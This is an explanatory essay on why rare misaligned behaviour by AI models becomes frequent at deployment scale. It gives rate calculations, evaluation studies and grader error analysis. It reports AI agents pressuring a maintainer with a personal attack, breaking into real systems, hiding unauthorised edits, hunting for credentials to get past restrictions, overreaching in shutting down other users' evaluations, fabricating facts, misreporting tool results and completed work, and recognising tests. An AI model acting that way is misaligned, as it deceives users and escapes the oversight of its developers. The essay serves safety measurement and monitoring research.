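# Rare misaligned behaviour in AI models deployed at massive scale

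## The argument from rare failures and large volume

A language model that behaves as its developers intend on almost every input can still cause many harmful incidents, because people use it so many times. This argument applies even to models without the hostile goals that AI safety researchers often worry about. The tests that developers run before release may be far too small to reveal such rare failures.

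An evaluation typically contains hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day, according to *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025). Anthropic's summary for general readers, of the same title, gives the example of a jailbreak, a prompt written to get round a model's safety training. The jailbreak might fail on each of several thousand attempts in testing and then succeed after a million attempts in real use.

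### Models, agents and runs

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes how probable each possible continuation is. Software then draws one continuation at random according to those probabilities, so the same input can produce different outputs. The network's weights, a very large set of numbers, store what it learned in training and normally stay fixed while people use the model.

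An agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop. The model writes a command, such as a web search or a file edit. Ordinary software runs the command and adds the result to the text the model reads before writing its next command. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) observe that developers are giving agents more tools and more permission to make decisions without human input, as in Project Vend, where an agent runs an office shop.

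An *instance* is one running copy of a model. All instances of a model share the same weights but receive different inputs. A *run* is one task that an instance carries out from start to finish in *steps*, such as replies and tool calls. A run can be a single reply or last for days. The *context* is everything the model receives as input at a given step, including instructions, conversation, files and tool results.

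### Why the same weights behave well in one context and badly in another

Training adjusts a model's weights to make desirable outputs likely on the training inputs. The model's behaviour on other inputs depends on how it generalises. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* argues that developers typically train for good average performance, which can leave the probability of rare, very harmful outputs uncontrolled.

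In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested a small-scale version of the problem by further training two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, on recipes. In one version of the data, 20% of the recipes were for fish dishes and included a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless recipes without fish. The researchers then asked the models general questions and sea-themed versions of the same questions, a hundred times each. The general questions drew no misaligned answers, but some sea-themed questions did, even though they had nothing to do with cooking. GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when the user complained of boredom on a fishing trip, and 4.3% of the time when the user asked how to make a quick buck in the maritime industry.

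Dubiński and colleagues call their setup small-scale and artificial, so these percentages are not estimates of rates in commercial products. They still think the mechanism carries over, because bad examples that slip into ordinary training are also diluted among good ones.

One explanation is that a single network can play many characters. Anthropic's proposed "persona selection model" treats a language model as something like an author or actor, with the helpful assistant as one of many roles. *RL creates split personas* extends this idea to reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for results. It proposes that the model learns to adopt whichever persona is most likely to earn the reward in each context, so it may cheat on one kind of task and behave impeccably on another. The essay presents no new experiments and says the framing is far from proven. The fish result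 fits this explanation, but it would also fit a simpler one, that the network has only learned to associate the sea with malice.

### Misaligned episodes and their neighbours

A *misaligned episode* is part of a run in which the model chooses to act against what its developer and user intend, rather than failing through lack of skill. Lynch and colleagues describe one from real use. An autonomous agent proposed a change to matplotlib, a software library, and a human maintainer rejected it. The agent then published a personal attack on the maintainer to push him into reversing the decision.

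Misuse and ordinary error fall outside the definition. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's account of its safety strategy, defines misuse as a user deliberately instructing a system to cause harm against the developer's wishes, for example to help a hacker attack critical infrastructure. In an ordinary error, which the paper calls a mistake, the system does not know that it will cause harm. The paper's example is an agent that runs a power grid and burns out a transmission line because it does not know the line needs maintenance.

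The important difference among misaligned models is how much their behaviour depends on the situation. *Context-dependent misalignment* appears only in some contexts, as with the model that turns malicious when someone mentions fishing. *Coherent misalignment* is a misaligned goal that persists across contexts. The Alignment Research Center describes a hypothetical engineering assistant that wants to cause large-scale harm, avoids suggesting anything dangerous during training, and looks for a chance to cause harm once its suggestions have real effects. Its goal would stay the same, but it would behave well or badly depending on its opportunities, so an observer could not use a list of good and bad outputs to tell which kind of misalignment it had. Research so far has not shown that any deployed frontier model has a persistent malign objective, according to CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model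 Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), an introduction for policymakers from a Washington research institute.

Error and misalignment are harder to tell apart in practice than in theory. In 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during security exercises. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Anthropic at first considered the incidents closer to operational failures, because the models' written reasoning kept referring to a simulation. Its researchers then re-ran the most worrying incident, which involved Claude Mythos 5, from several points, and edited the context to make it clearer that the environment was real. The model mostly carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the incidents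 to biased reasoning and recklessness, which it counts as misalignment, though it found no goals beyond the assigned task.

A model's behaviour can also vary by chance within a single context. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) gave models the same task at least 30 times and split their errors into bias (a consistent wrong outcome) and variance (outcomes that change between attempts). The longer the models reasoned and acted, the larger the share of error that came from variance. Hägele and colleagues conclude that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Most of the tasks were exam questions and programming problems, and the models dated from 2025, so the evidence bears more directly on models' skill than on their choices.

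### The premises

The argument has seven premises.

1. People and companies run the leading models an enormous number of times.
2. The rate of misaligned episodes is low, but it is not zero.
3. Tests before release cannot reveal rates that low.
4. Models do not meet dangerous contexts at random, since some people and some processes seek them out or create them.
5. Long runs add exposure, because each further step is another opportunity for an episode.
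6. Copies of a model can fail together, because they share weights and often share inputs.
7. Some episodes do serious harm.

If all seven premises hold, a widely used model will produce serious misaligned episodes that its developers did not see in testing, and may produce many at once. The next sections test each premise in turn.

The conclusion that episodes will happen requires only heavy use and a rate above zero. The weakness of testing explains why they would come as a surprise. Long runs and the selection of dangerous contexts push the rate above what a random sample of short tests would suggest. Shared failures affect when episodes happen, and so whether anyone can respond to one before the next. Without the premise about serious harm, the argument shows only that minor problems will keep occurring.

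There is already evidence that the rate is above zero. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) measured misbehaviour in samples of ChatGPT conversations. A form of reward hacking they call "calculator hacking" appeared in 35.2 of every 100,000 GPT-5.4 responses, compared with the 1.7 they had forecast before release.

But each kind of behaviour has its own rate, so the rate of petty cheating is not a reliable estimate of the rate of sabotage. Anthropic scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, mostly from its own testing and training, and found no incidents as severe as the four it already knew of, which comprised seven runs. This suggests that severe episodes are much rarer than petty ones, but it does not give a rate for deployment, because the transcripts were not a sample of customers' use and an earlier scan had missed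 one of the four.

### Expected episodes and the chance of at least one

The *deployment distribution* is the mix of contexts that a model meets in real use, with their frequencies. The *elicitation probability* of an input is the chance that this input produces a given behaviour when the model is sampled once. Jones and colleagues estimate it by sampling many outputs for one query and counting the share that show the behaviour. For agents it is simplest to treat a whole run as one sample and the task, with its surroundings, as the input. Write D(x) for the frequency of input x in deployment and q(x) for its elicitation probability. The average over the deployment distribution is then

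p = Σ D(x) × q(x), summed over all inputs x.

This p is the chance that a run picked at random from real use contains the behaviour. Very different models can have the same p. For example, p is one in a million if one context in a million always triggers the behaviour and the rest never do, but also if every context triggers it once in a million tries. Ordinary users would notice no difference, but an attacker who found a triggering context in the first model could produce the behaviour on demand.

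For N runs, the expected number of episodes is

N × p.

The chance of at least one episode follows in two steps. A single run passes without an episode with probability 1 − p, and N independent runs all pass without one with probability (1 − p)^N. So the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − p)^N,

which is very close to 1 − e^(−Np) when p is small. Jones and colleagues use a more general version, which they call aggregate risk, where every query keeps its own elicitation probability: 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

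In a hypothetical deployment with 10 million runs a day and a p of one in a million, the expected number of episodes is 10 a day. The chance of a day without any is e^(−10), about 1 in 22,000, so such a day would occur about once every 60 years on average. If the developer had tested the model on 10,000 runs drawn from the same distribution, the chance of seeing even one episode would have been about 1%. The table varies p and keeps the rest of the example the same.

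| p | Expected episodes a day | Chance of at least one in a day | Chance that a 10,000-run test shows one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | almost 100% | 63% |
| 1 in 1 million | 10 | 99.995% | 1% |
| 1 in 10 million | 1 | 63% | 0.1% |
| 1 in 1 billion | 0.01 | 1% | 0.001% |

Even at the rate in the bottom row, a year of this deployment (3.65 billion runs) gives between three and four expected episodes and a 97% chance of at least one.

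Real tests can be much larger than 10,000 runs and still be too small to detect very rare failures. Before looking at their results, Williams and colleagues registered that they would check for any new misaligned behaviour that occurred in about 0.003% of ChatGPT traffic or more. A behaviour with a probability of one in a million is about 30 times rarer than that.

Large volume does not make a failure likely, however, if p is small enough. The Alignment Research Center points out that catastrophic actions are too complex for a system to take by accident. In its toy calculation, a catastrophe requires 20 independent features of the network to be active together, each with probability one in a hundred, so the chance is 10^(−40). At that rate, no realistic volume of use would make a catastrophe likely. For the worst outcomes, the argument therefore requires contexts in which a model deliberately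 takes a harmful course, because chance in sampling will not produce a long and competent attack. The Claude incidents are evidence that such contexts exist, at least where the assigned task is itself an attack.

Both formulas assume a fixed p, and the formula for the chance of at least one episode also assumes that runs are independent. Neither assumption is safe. If runs are not independent, the formula for the expected number still holds, because averages add up however the runs are related, but the formula for the chance of at least one does not. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a shared fault makes one run in a thousand misaligned on one day in a thousand, and that no runs are misaligned on other days. The average p is still one in a million and the long-run average is still 10 episodes a day, but they come about 10,000 at a time, on days that are years apart on average.

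p is not constant either. Williams and colleagues found that the rates of many misbehaviours varied more while a single ChatGPT model was in use than they changed when a new model replaced it, although OpenAI was also changing the models' standing instructions during that time. Attackers, longer runs and new tools can also change p. Later sections drop both assumptions.

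## How much models are used, and how often they misbehave

The expected number of misaligned episodes is N × p, where N is the number of runs and p is the chance that a run contains an episode. Developers publish evidence about both, but they usually measure usage in people and misbehaviour in replies or conversations, so the units have to be converted before the two can be multiplied.

### Users, messages and agents

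OpenAI's ChatGPT has more than 1.2 billion weekly users and more than 100 million paying users, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026), which covers a December 2 press briefing. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's* reports that ChatGPT passed one billion weekly users in August and reached 1.2 billion by late September. These figures all come from OpenAI. Anthropic disclosed about 40 million customers when it went public in November.

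The argument depends on the number of runs, so the count of weekly users has to be converted into messages. If every weekly user sends at least one message, 1.2 billion users send at least 170 million messages a day. The real total must be much higher, since this minimum counts only one message a week from people who may send dozens. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) adds that people use the product more often, and for more kinds of tasks, over time. Images alone come to 1.5 billion a week, or more than 200 million a day. The worked example in the previous section assumed 10 million runs a day. If each reply counts as a run, ChatGPT alone has at least 17 times that many.

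Agents are harder to count because their runs vary so much in length. Roughly 30,000 agents run at once on Anthropic's main internal platform, but that figure gives a number of runs only in combination with their average length:

runs per day = agents running at once × 24 ÷ average length of a run in hours.

Assuming an average run of one hour, 30,000 agents would complete 720,000 runs a day. Assuming eight hours, they would complete 90,000. An automated system that monitors OpenAI's own coding agents covered tens of millions of runs in five months, according to SecurityBrief New Zealand, a trade news site. If that means at least 20 million, those agents averaged more than 130,000 runs a day.

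Consumers now have agents that work without supervision too. In September OpenAI introduced "dots", personal agents that are always on and act without a prompt, and in December it extended them to its $20-a-month plan. A dot watches the user's email and calendar for changes and has its own remote computer for browsing the web. With the user's permission it can log in to websites and pay for things, though according to Mediasat the user confirms every payment. Because dots are always on, their number of runs isn't limited by how often people type something, as a chatbot's is.

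### Replaying real conversations with a new model

The most detailed evidence about p comes from the OpenAI study by Williams and colleagues cited in the previous section. Developers often test a new model on prompts chosen because they are difficult or have provoked misbehaviour before. The failure rate on such prompts is a poor guide to the rate in ordinary use, which Williams and colleagues wanted to forecast before release.

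The researchers sampled user messages at random from recent ChatGPT conversations with an older model and kept each conversation only up to that message (the *prefix*). The candidate model then wrote the next reply. An automated audit searched the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody had listed yet. For the known kinds, GPT-5 Thinking labelled each reply according to written criteria. The share of replies with a given label was the forecast of how often that behaviour would occur after release. Once the new model was released, the researchers applied the same criteria to its real replies and compared the results.

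These rates are per assistant turn, meaning one reply by the model. The grader labelled only the last reply of each conversation it read, so the rates do not give the share of conversations or users that encountered the behaviour. The researchers also simulated several turns in preliminary experiments and found no meaningful improvement.

The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 with the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. It excluded ChatGPT Enterprise, the coding product Codex, software that calls the models directly, conversations with file attachments, and users who had not let OpenAI use their data. The rates therefore describe consumer chat and may not hold for agents that can do more damage.

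Eleven of the 20 behaviour categories concern disallowed content, such as hate or help with violent crime. Many of those cases are closer to misuse than to misalignment, since the user asks for the content and the model complies. Eight categories cover ways a model misleads or shortchanges the user, and these are the closest to misaligned episodes. The last is evaluation awareness, where a model recognises that it is being tested. The table gives six examples, with rates per 100,000 replies.

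| Category | What the grader counted | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | Presents something as true although its own reasoning indicates otherwise | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Misrepresented work | Claims to have finished a task when it has not | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Lying about tools | Misstates or invents the results of a tool | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
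| Sexual content | Produces disallowed sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Calculator hacking | Uses the web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Extremism | Praises, promotes or assists extremist causes | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |

Fabricated facts appeared in about one reply in 310. The researchers expected the rate to halve, but it rose by a fifth. GPT-5.4 lied about tools three times as often as GPT-5.2, and the forecast for that rate was only 4% too low. The largest forecasting error was for calculator hacking. The forecast implied a sharp fall, but the rate tripled, reaching 21 times the forecast.

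### How good the forecasts were

In the main result of Williams and colleagues, simulation correctly predicted whether a rate would rise or fall in 12 of 13 cases where it changed by a factor of at least 1.5. OpenAI's usual test, a set of prompts that had provoked misbehaviour before, got 7 of the 13 right. This comparison covers only disallowed content, the one group for which the usual test exists, so it excludes the calculator-hacking error. Across all categories, simulation got the direction right in 84% of large changes.

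Only four of those 13 predictions were for GPT-5.4, and the researchers froze them before looking at the outcomes. All four were correct. The other nine come from retrospective studies of earlier releases. The only incorrect prediction was that sexual content would fall in GPT-5.2, when it rose from 53.0 to 88.7 per 100,000.

A simpler method, which assumes that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the old one, did better than the usual test. Williams and colleagues had registered the hypothesis that simulation would beat this method, but the results did not support it. Simulation scored better in 11 of 20 categories, but no better on average. It gave the closer estimate in 8 of the 11 categories where rates had changed by a factor of 1.5 or more. But a developer does not know before release which categories those will be, which limits how useful the result is for deciding about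 a release.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary of the study, reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 per 100,000 would typically produce a forecast of about 15 or 7. The largest errors were roughly ten times bigger. To find their source, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. Because the model and the conversations were the same as in real use, any remaining gap had to come from the simulation software. That software caused most of the large errors, including most of the error on calculator hacking. With a perfect copy of the production software, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. OpenAI says it has since fixed the main fault it suspected.

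Simulation can also find unexpected kinds of misbehaviour. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the automated audit would have caught it before release. But this is only one success, it was established afterwards, and the behaviour was fairly common.

### Whether a model can tell that it is in a test

If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, rates of misbehaviour measured in tests will be too low. Williams and colleagues asked a separate copy of GPT-5.2 to judge whether each of a set of GPT-5.2 transcripts came from a test. It said yes for 5.4% of real conversations, 5.1% of simulated ones and 98.9% to 100% of transcripts from several sets of conventional tests. The reasons it gave were mostly obvious features of format, such as exam-style questions. Some of the real conversations it mistook for tests came from users trying out the model's abilities or asking for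 help with schoolwork.

This measures whether a model can recognise a test when asked. The researchers also searched the written reasoning of the model that had done the task. That model mentioned an alignment test in 0.018% of real conversations and 0.007% of simulated ones, but in 26.8% of tests for scheming (covertly working against the people in charge). Reasoning about oversight more broadly, which the paper calls metagaming, appeared in 0.12% of real conversations, 0.076% of simulated ones, and 62% of the scheming tests. So simulated conversations are far closer to real use than conventional tests are, though the model mentioned testing somewhat less often in them.

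### Simulating the tools of a coding agent

Replaying a chat requires only text, but a coding agent reads files, runs programs and calls online services, and its next step depends on what comes back. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems would risk the harm that the researchers want to forecast. Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model simulate the tools by reading the unreleased model's commands and writing plausible results.

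They tested this on about 120,000 runs by OpenAI employees' coding agents. The simulating model received the original run, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past commands with their results, and read-only access to network services. To measure realism, another model saw a real continuation and a simulated one and had to pick the real one. Without the extra material, it mistook the simulation for the real one in 11.6% of cases. With all of it, the figure rose to 49.5%, almost the 50% that guessing would give.

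When GPT-5.4 replayed its own runs, the misbehaviour rates were close to the real ones. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 was more misaligned than GPT-5.4 in most categories in this simulation. This part of the study covered agents working for OpenAI's own staff and included no comparison with outside customers' agents.

People outside OpenAI cannot sample its private conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 that users had agreed to release. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 using recent private data, so outsiders can get a rough idea of how often common misbehaviour occurs.

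Williams and colleagues write that a catastrophic failure occurring once in 10 million conversations would be unlikely to appear in a simulation of one million. The chance of seeing it at least once would be about 10%. OpenAI puts the detection limit of its experiments at one in 200,000 messages. In the hypothetical deployment with 10 million runs a day, a behaviour at that limit would occur about 50 times a day if each run were a single message. A later section covers techniques for estimating rarer failures.

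### Rates from other monitoring of real use

OpenAI's monitoring of its own coding agents provides a second, larger sample. About 1,000 conversations over five months triggered alerts of moderate severity, many of them from staff deliberately trying to provoke misbehaviour. None triggered the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious misalignment such as coherent scheming. If the system covered at least 20 million runs, the rate of moderate alerts was at most 5 per 100,000 runs. SecurityBrief New Zealand also reports OpenAI's claim that the monitor flagged every interaction that employees had reported through other channels. This is some evidence that the monitor rarely misses misbehaviour, but only the kind a person would notice.

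Anthropic has published similar figures for Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it gave to a limited group of partners in April 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports what an automated monitor found in internal use, mostly with earlier versions of the model:

- The model tried to get round restrictions in less than 0.01% of completions (a completion is one output by the model). For example, when it lacked a password or access key that it needed, it sometimes searched for one.
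- Clearly dishonest behaviour appeared in less than 0.0002% of completions. When asked to find security flaws in a program, earlier versions occasionally inserted flaws and presented them as existing ones. This happened only in an isolated test environment.
- Clear attempts to cover up wrongdoing appeared in fewer than one in a million transcripts of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In one case the model found a way to edit files without permission and then made sure that the edits would not appear in the change history. The monitor found no clear cover-ups by the final version.

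The system card also gives a much higher figure for destructive actions, 0.3%, but that is a share of constructed test scenarios. In these, the model worked under time pressure, with no human to consult, on a task that was hard to finish without side effects. The figure does not estimate how often the model takes destructive actions in real use.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) found higher rates of a different problem in ordinary conversations. The study covered 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week of December 2025, and the aim was to find those that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, and a second rated the potential for distortion in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. The second model rated 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300, as having severe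 potential to distort the user's picture of reality. At this level, Claude confirmed delusional beliefs or supplied fabricated information. In one group of conversations, it told users who believed they were under surveillance that everyday events proved it.

The word "potential" matters because a transcript seldom shows what the user went on to believe or do. Sharma and colleagues found signs that a distorted belief had taken hold in 0.048% of conversations, which they consider a lower bound. It is also unclear how many of these conversations contain misaligned episodes. Anthropic does not want Claude to confirm delusions, but a model may do so because it misjudges what is true, which would be an error rather than misalignment. Users rated the conversations with moderate or severe potential more favourably than average, so a model trained on user approval could also learn to confirm delusions.

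The rate depends heavily on the subject. Moderate or severe potential of any of the three kinds appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software development, which made up roughly 40% of use. If more people asked Claude for relationship advice, the overall rate would rise even if the model stayed the same.

The next table puts these rates side by side, all per 100,000 of their own unit.

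| Source | Unit | What the monitor or grader counted | Rate per 100,000 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Williams and colleagues | Reply in consumer ChatGPT | Fabricated facts, GPT-5.4 | 322 |
| Williams and colleagues | Reply in consumer ChatGPT | Calculator hacking, GPT-5.4 | 35 |
| Sharma and colleagues | Conversation on Claude.ai | Severe potential to distort reality | 76 |
| SecurityBrief New Zealand | Run by an OpenAI coding agent | Moderate alerts, including deliberate provocations | At most 5, if there were 20 million runs |
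| Anthropic | Completion in internal use | Attempts to get round restrictions | Under 10 |
| Anthropic | Completion in internal use | Clearly dishonest behaviour | Under 0.2 |
| Anthropic | Claude Code transcript | Clear cover-ups | Under 0.1 |

The rows are not directly comparable because a single agent run can contain hundreds of completions, so a low rate per completion can mean a much higher rate per run. If a run contained 200 completions, a limit of 10 per 100,000 completions would still allow up to 2% of runs to contain an attempt to get round a restriction.

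### Multiplying a rate by a volume

Take the observed rate of fabricated facts, 322.3 per 100,000 replies, and ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users, and suppose that each user receives one reply a week:

1,200,000,000 × 322.3 ÷ 100,000 ≈ 3.9 million replies a week.

This calculation is only an illustration. One reply a week per user is certainly too low. The calculation also assumes that misbehaviour is as common across all ChatGPT replies as in the sampled GPT-5.4 Thinking replies, although many users receive replies from other models and the sample left out several kinds of use. In a similar calculation, Sharma and colleagues assume a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day and expect about 76,000 of them to have severe potential to distort the user's view of reality.

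The same multiplication gives far smaller numbers for more serious behaviour. Anthropic's upper limit for cover-ups is one in a million, the rate that produced 10 episodes a day in the previous section's example. The true number could be much smaller, especially because the limit comes from earlier versions of one model, used by Anthropic's staff.

N and p also influence each other. Anthropic calls Claude Mythos Preview its best-aligned model by essentially every measure it has, but believes it probably poses the greatest alignment-related risk of any model the company had released up to then. This is because people give a more capable and reliable model harder tasks and more access, and watch it less. Anthropic compares the model to an experienced mountain guide, whose clients may end up in more danger than a novice's because the guide takes them to more dangerous places. Better training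 lowers p for a given task, but it can also increase the number of runs and the damage a bad run can do.

### Minor episodes and mistaken graders

Nearly all the misbehaviour counted in the high rates is trivial. When a model does a sum in the web browser and pretends to have searched, hardly anyone is harmed. One of OpenAI's categories, confirmation hacking, counts replies that ask for needless confirmation before doing a task. The high rates show that models mislead people in ordinary use without any attacker, but they do not show how often a model will do something dangerous.

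There is much less evidence about serious episodes. OpenAI's monitor raised no alerts of the highest severity in tens of millions of runs. Anthropic reports a few dozen significant incidents during its internal use of Claude Mythos Preview, nearly all with earlier versions. In one, a researcher asked the model to stop a single evaluation, and it also shut down similar evaluations belonging to other users, despite specific warnings to be careful. The published figures mostly give limits on the rate of significant incidents rather than estimates of it.

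The graders are the second problem, because all of these rates depend on them. Suppose that a behaviour has a true rate r, that the grader catches a share s of the real cases, and that it wrongly flags a share f of the innocent ones. The share of runs that it flags is then

s × r + f × (1 − r).

The first term counts real episodes and the second counts false alarms. When r is tiny, almost every run is innocent, so even a very small f can produce more false alarms than there are real episodes. The table shows this for the deployment of 10 million runs a day, with a hypothetical grader that catches 90% of real episodes and wrongly flags 0.1% of innocent runs.

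| True rate | Real episodes a day | Caught | False alarms | Share of flags that are real | Rate the grader reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 per 100,000 | 30,000 | 27,000 | 9,970 | 73% | 370 per 100,000 |
| 30 per 100,000 | 3,000 | 2,700 | 9,997 | 21% | 127 per 100,000 |
| 0.1 per 100,000 | 10 | 9 | about 10,000 | 0.09% | 100 per 100,000 |

In the top row, the grader's estimate is off by about a quarter, which hardly matters. In the bottom row, the estimate is a thousand times the true rate, so a person reviewing the flagged transcripts would read more than a thousand of them for each real episode.

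A researcher who knows s and f can correct the reported rate by subtracting f and dividing by s − f. This works well for common behaviours but badly for rare ones, because a small error in f then affects the estimate more than the true rate does. If the researcher in the bottom row believed that f was 0.10% when it was really 0.11%, the corrected estimate would be about a hundred times too high.

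Real graders must raise false alarms less often than the invented one. The grader for extremism flagged 4.6 of every 100,000 GPT-5.4 replies, so its false alarms cannot have exceeded that rate. Anthropic's monitor found clear cover-ups in fewer than one transcript in a million, so its false alarms for that behaviour must be rarer still. But these low totals do not show how many of the flagged cases were real. For the extremism grader, the share could be anywhere from none to nearly all.

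Published checks of graders are often too coarse to show how many of the conversations rated severe really are severe. Sharma and colleagues found that over 95% of their classifier's ratings fell within one level of the human rating, but by that standard, rating a moderate conversation as severe still counts as agreement. To use invented numbers, if moderate cases were ten times as common as severe ones, and the classifier rated one in ten moderate cases as severe while rating all the severe ones correctly, half of the conversations it rated severe would be moderate.

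Human review helps when there are few enough flags for people to read. OpenAI's safety and security teams were given 1,000 moderate alerts to review over five months, or about seven a day. A team could not do the same with 10,000 a day. It could use a second automated grader to filter the first one's flags before people review them, but the benefit would depend on how much the two graders' mistakes differ, and graders that run on the same model may well make the same mistakes.

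Reviewing flagged episodes cannot recover the ones the grader missed. If the grader misses a tenth of ordinary cases, the measured rate falls by only a tenth, whereas false alarms can distort it far more. Misses are more serious when a model deliberately hides what it does, because the grader is then less likely to catch the episodes that matter most. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that their detection of deceptive behaviour often depends on the model writing its intentions into its reasoning. They think models generally do this today, but warn that future models may reason less legibly, leave out important steps or learn to obscure their intent.

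## Why good average results reveal little about rare failures

Suppose a developer runs a new model on 10,000 tasks sampled from real use, and a perfect grader reads every transcript and finds no misaligned episodes. This is the best possible result for a test of that size, but the model might still produce thousands of misaligned episodes a day once it is released.

### The rule of three

As before, p is the chance that a run contains an episode, so n independent runs are all clean with probability (1 − p)^n. A clean test cannot show that p is zero, but a high p would make a clean test unlikely. The usual convention is to reject any p that would give a clean test less than a 5% chance. The highest p that remains is the solution of

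(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

Medical statisticians call this the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) urged surgeons to remember it when they read about an operation with a complication rate of zero. *The First Positive*, an article on false positives in medical testing, gives the exact limit for 13,000 trials as 2.9954/13,000, which is close to the rule's 3/13,000.

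The 3/n limit means only that a clean test would have been unlikely if the true rate p were any higher. It is therefore also a useful measure of a test's *detection floor*, the lowest rate at which a test of a given size is likely to reveal a behaviour. A behaviour with that rate would appear at least once in 95% of such tests. The limit is not an estimate of p, which may be far lower, and it doesn't mean that p has a 95% chance of lying below 3/n.

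The table applies the rule to the hypothetical deployment of 10 million runs a day.

| Clean test runs | 95% upper limit on p | Episodes a day at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 3,000 |
| 1 million | 3 in 1 million | 30 |
| 3 million | 1 in 1 million | 10 |
| 30 million | 1 in 10 million | 1 |
| 3 billion | 1 in 1 billion | 0.01 |

The developer needs 30 million clean runs, equal to three days of the entire deployment's traffic, to show that the model will cause no more than one episode a day. The requirement is three days of traffic at any volume, so a developer who wants this assurance has to test more as the product becomes more popular. The test also has to be free of episodes, because a single one raises the upper limit on the episode rate from 3/n to about 4.7/n. One episode in 10,000 runs would therefore be compatible with as many as 4,700 a day.

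### Aircraft software and self-driving cars

Safety engineers faced the same statistical problem decades ago, when the rules for civil aircraft began to require that some equipment fail less than once in a billion hours. In response, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) argued in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that nobody could demonstrate such reliability for complex software before it went into service. They concluded that even testing, redundant design and good engineering practice together would often fall short by several orders of magnitude.

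In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) calculate how long engineers would have to test a system to see a rare failure. A flight control system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight fails about once in 10 billion hours. Engineers testing one copy would wait 1,141,550 years on average to see a failure. With 10,000 copies they would wait 114 years, but such systems are so expensive that they could rarely afford more than ten.

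Fixing each fault as it appears does not solve the problem either. Butler and Finelli analysed an experiment in which programmers removed faults from a program one by one. The program failed on 98% of inputs after the first repair and on about 0.08% after the sixth. If this trend continued, the program would reach the aircraft standard after 23 repairs, but finding the last fault would take about 340,000 years because the remaining faults would be so rare. Language model developers use a similar cycle called adversarial training, in which testers look for inputs that cause harmful behaviour and the developer trains the model until those inputs no longer cause it. The Alignment Research Center notes that as harmful inputs become rarer, testers may be unable to find even one.

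Kalra and Paddock (2016) estimated in *Driving to Safety* that self-driving cars would have to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their reliability in terms of deaths and injuries. Existing test fleets would need tens and sometimes hundreds of years to drive that far. The rule of three gives the lower end of the range. If human drivers cause roughly one death per 100 million miles, self-driving cars would have to drive 300 million miles without a death to show that they are no worse.

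Measuring more common events takes much less driving. Bishop (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, a message to a mailing list on system safety, suggested counting crashes instead of deaths, because seat belts and airbags will stop crashes from becoming fatal whoever is driving. By his reading of Kalra and Paddock's graph, a million miles would be enough, which 100 cars could drive in a year. This works only if the ratio of deaths to crashes is about the same for self-driving cars as for human drivers. For language models, nobody has established a comparable ratio between petty cheating and sabotage.

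Language models are in one respect easier to test than aircraft, because a developer can run many copies at once. The OpenAI study in the previous section covered about 1.3 million conversations. If a behaviour never appeared in that many independent samples, the upper limit on its rate would be 2.3 in a million. Faster computers have given software engineers a similar advantage, and Littlewood and Strigini (2011) observe in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that very large simulated tests are now feasible. The main doubt is then about the test harness (the software that runs the test) and the test oracle (whatever judges the results). OpenAI's largest forecasting errors came from its simulation software, which corresponds to the harness, while the grader corresponds to the oracle.

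### Two models with the same average

The rule of three assumes that each run is drawn independently from the deployment distribution. Researchers often instead choose a limited set of inputs and sample the model many times on each. Whether this matters depends on how the failures are spread across inputs.

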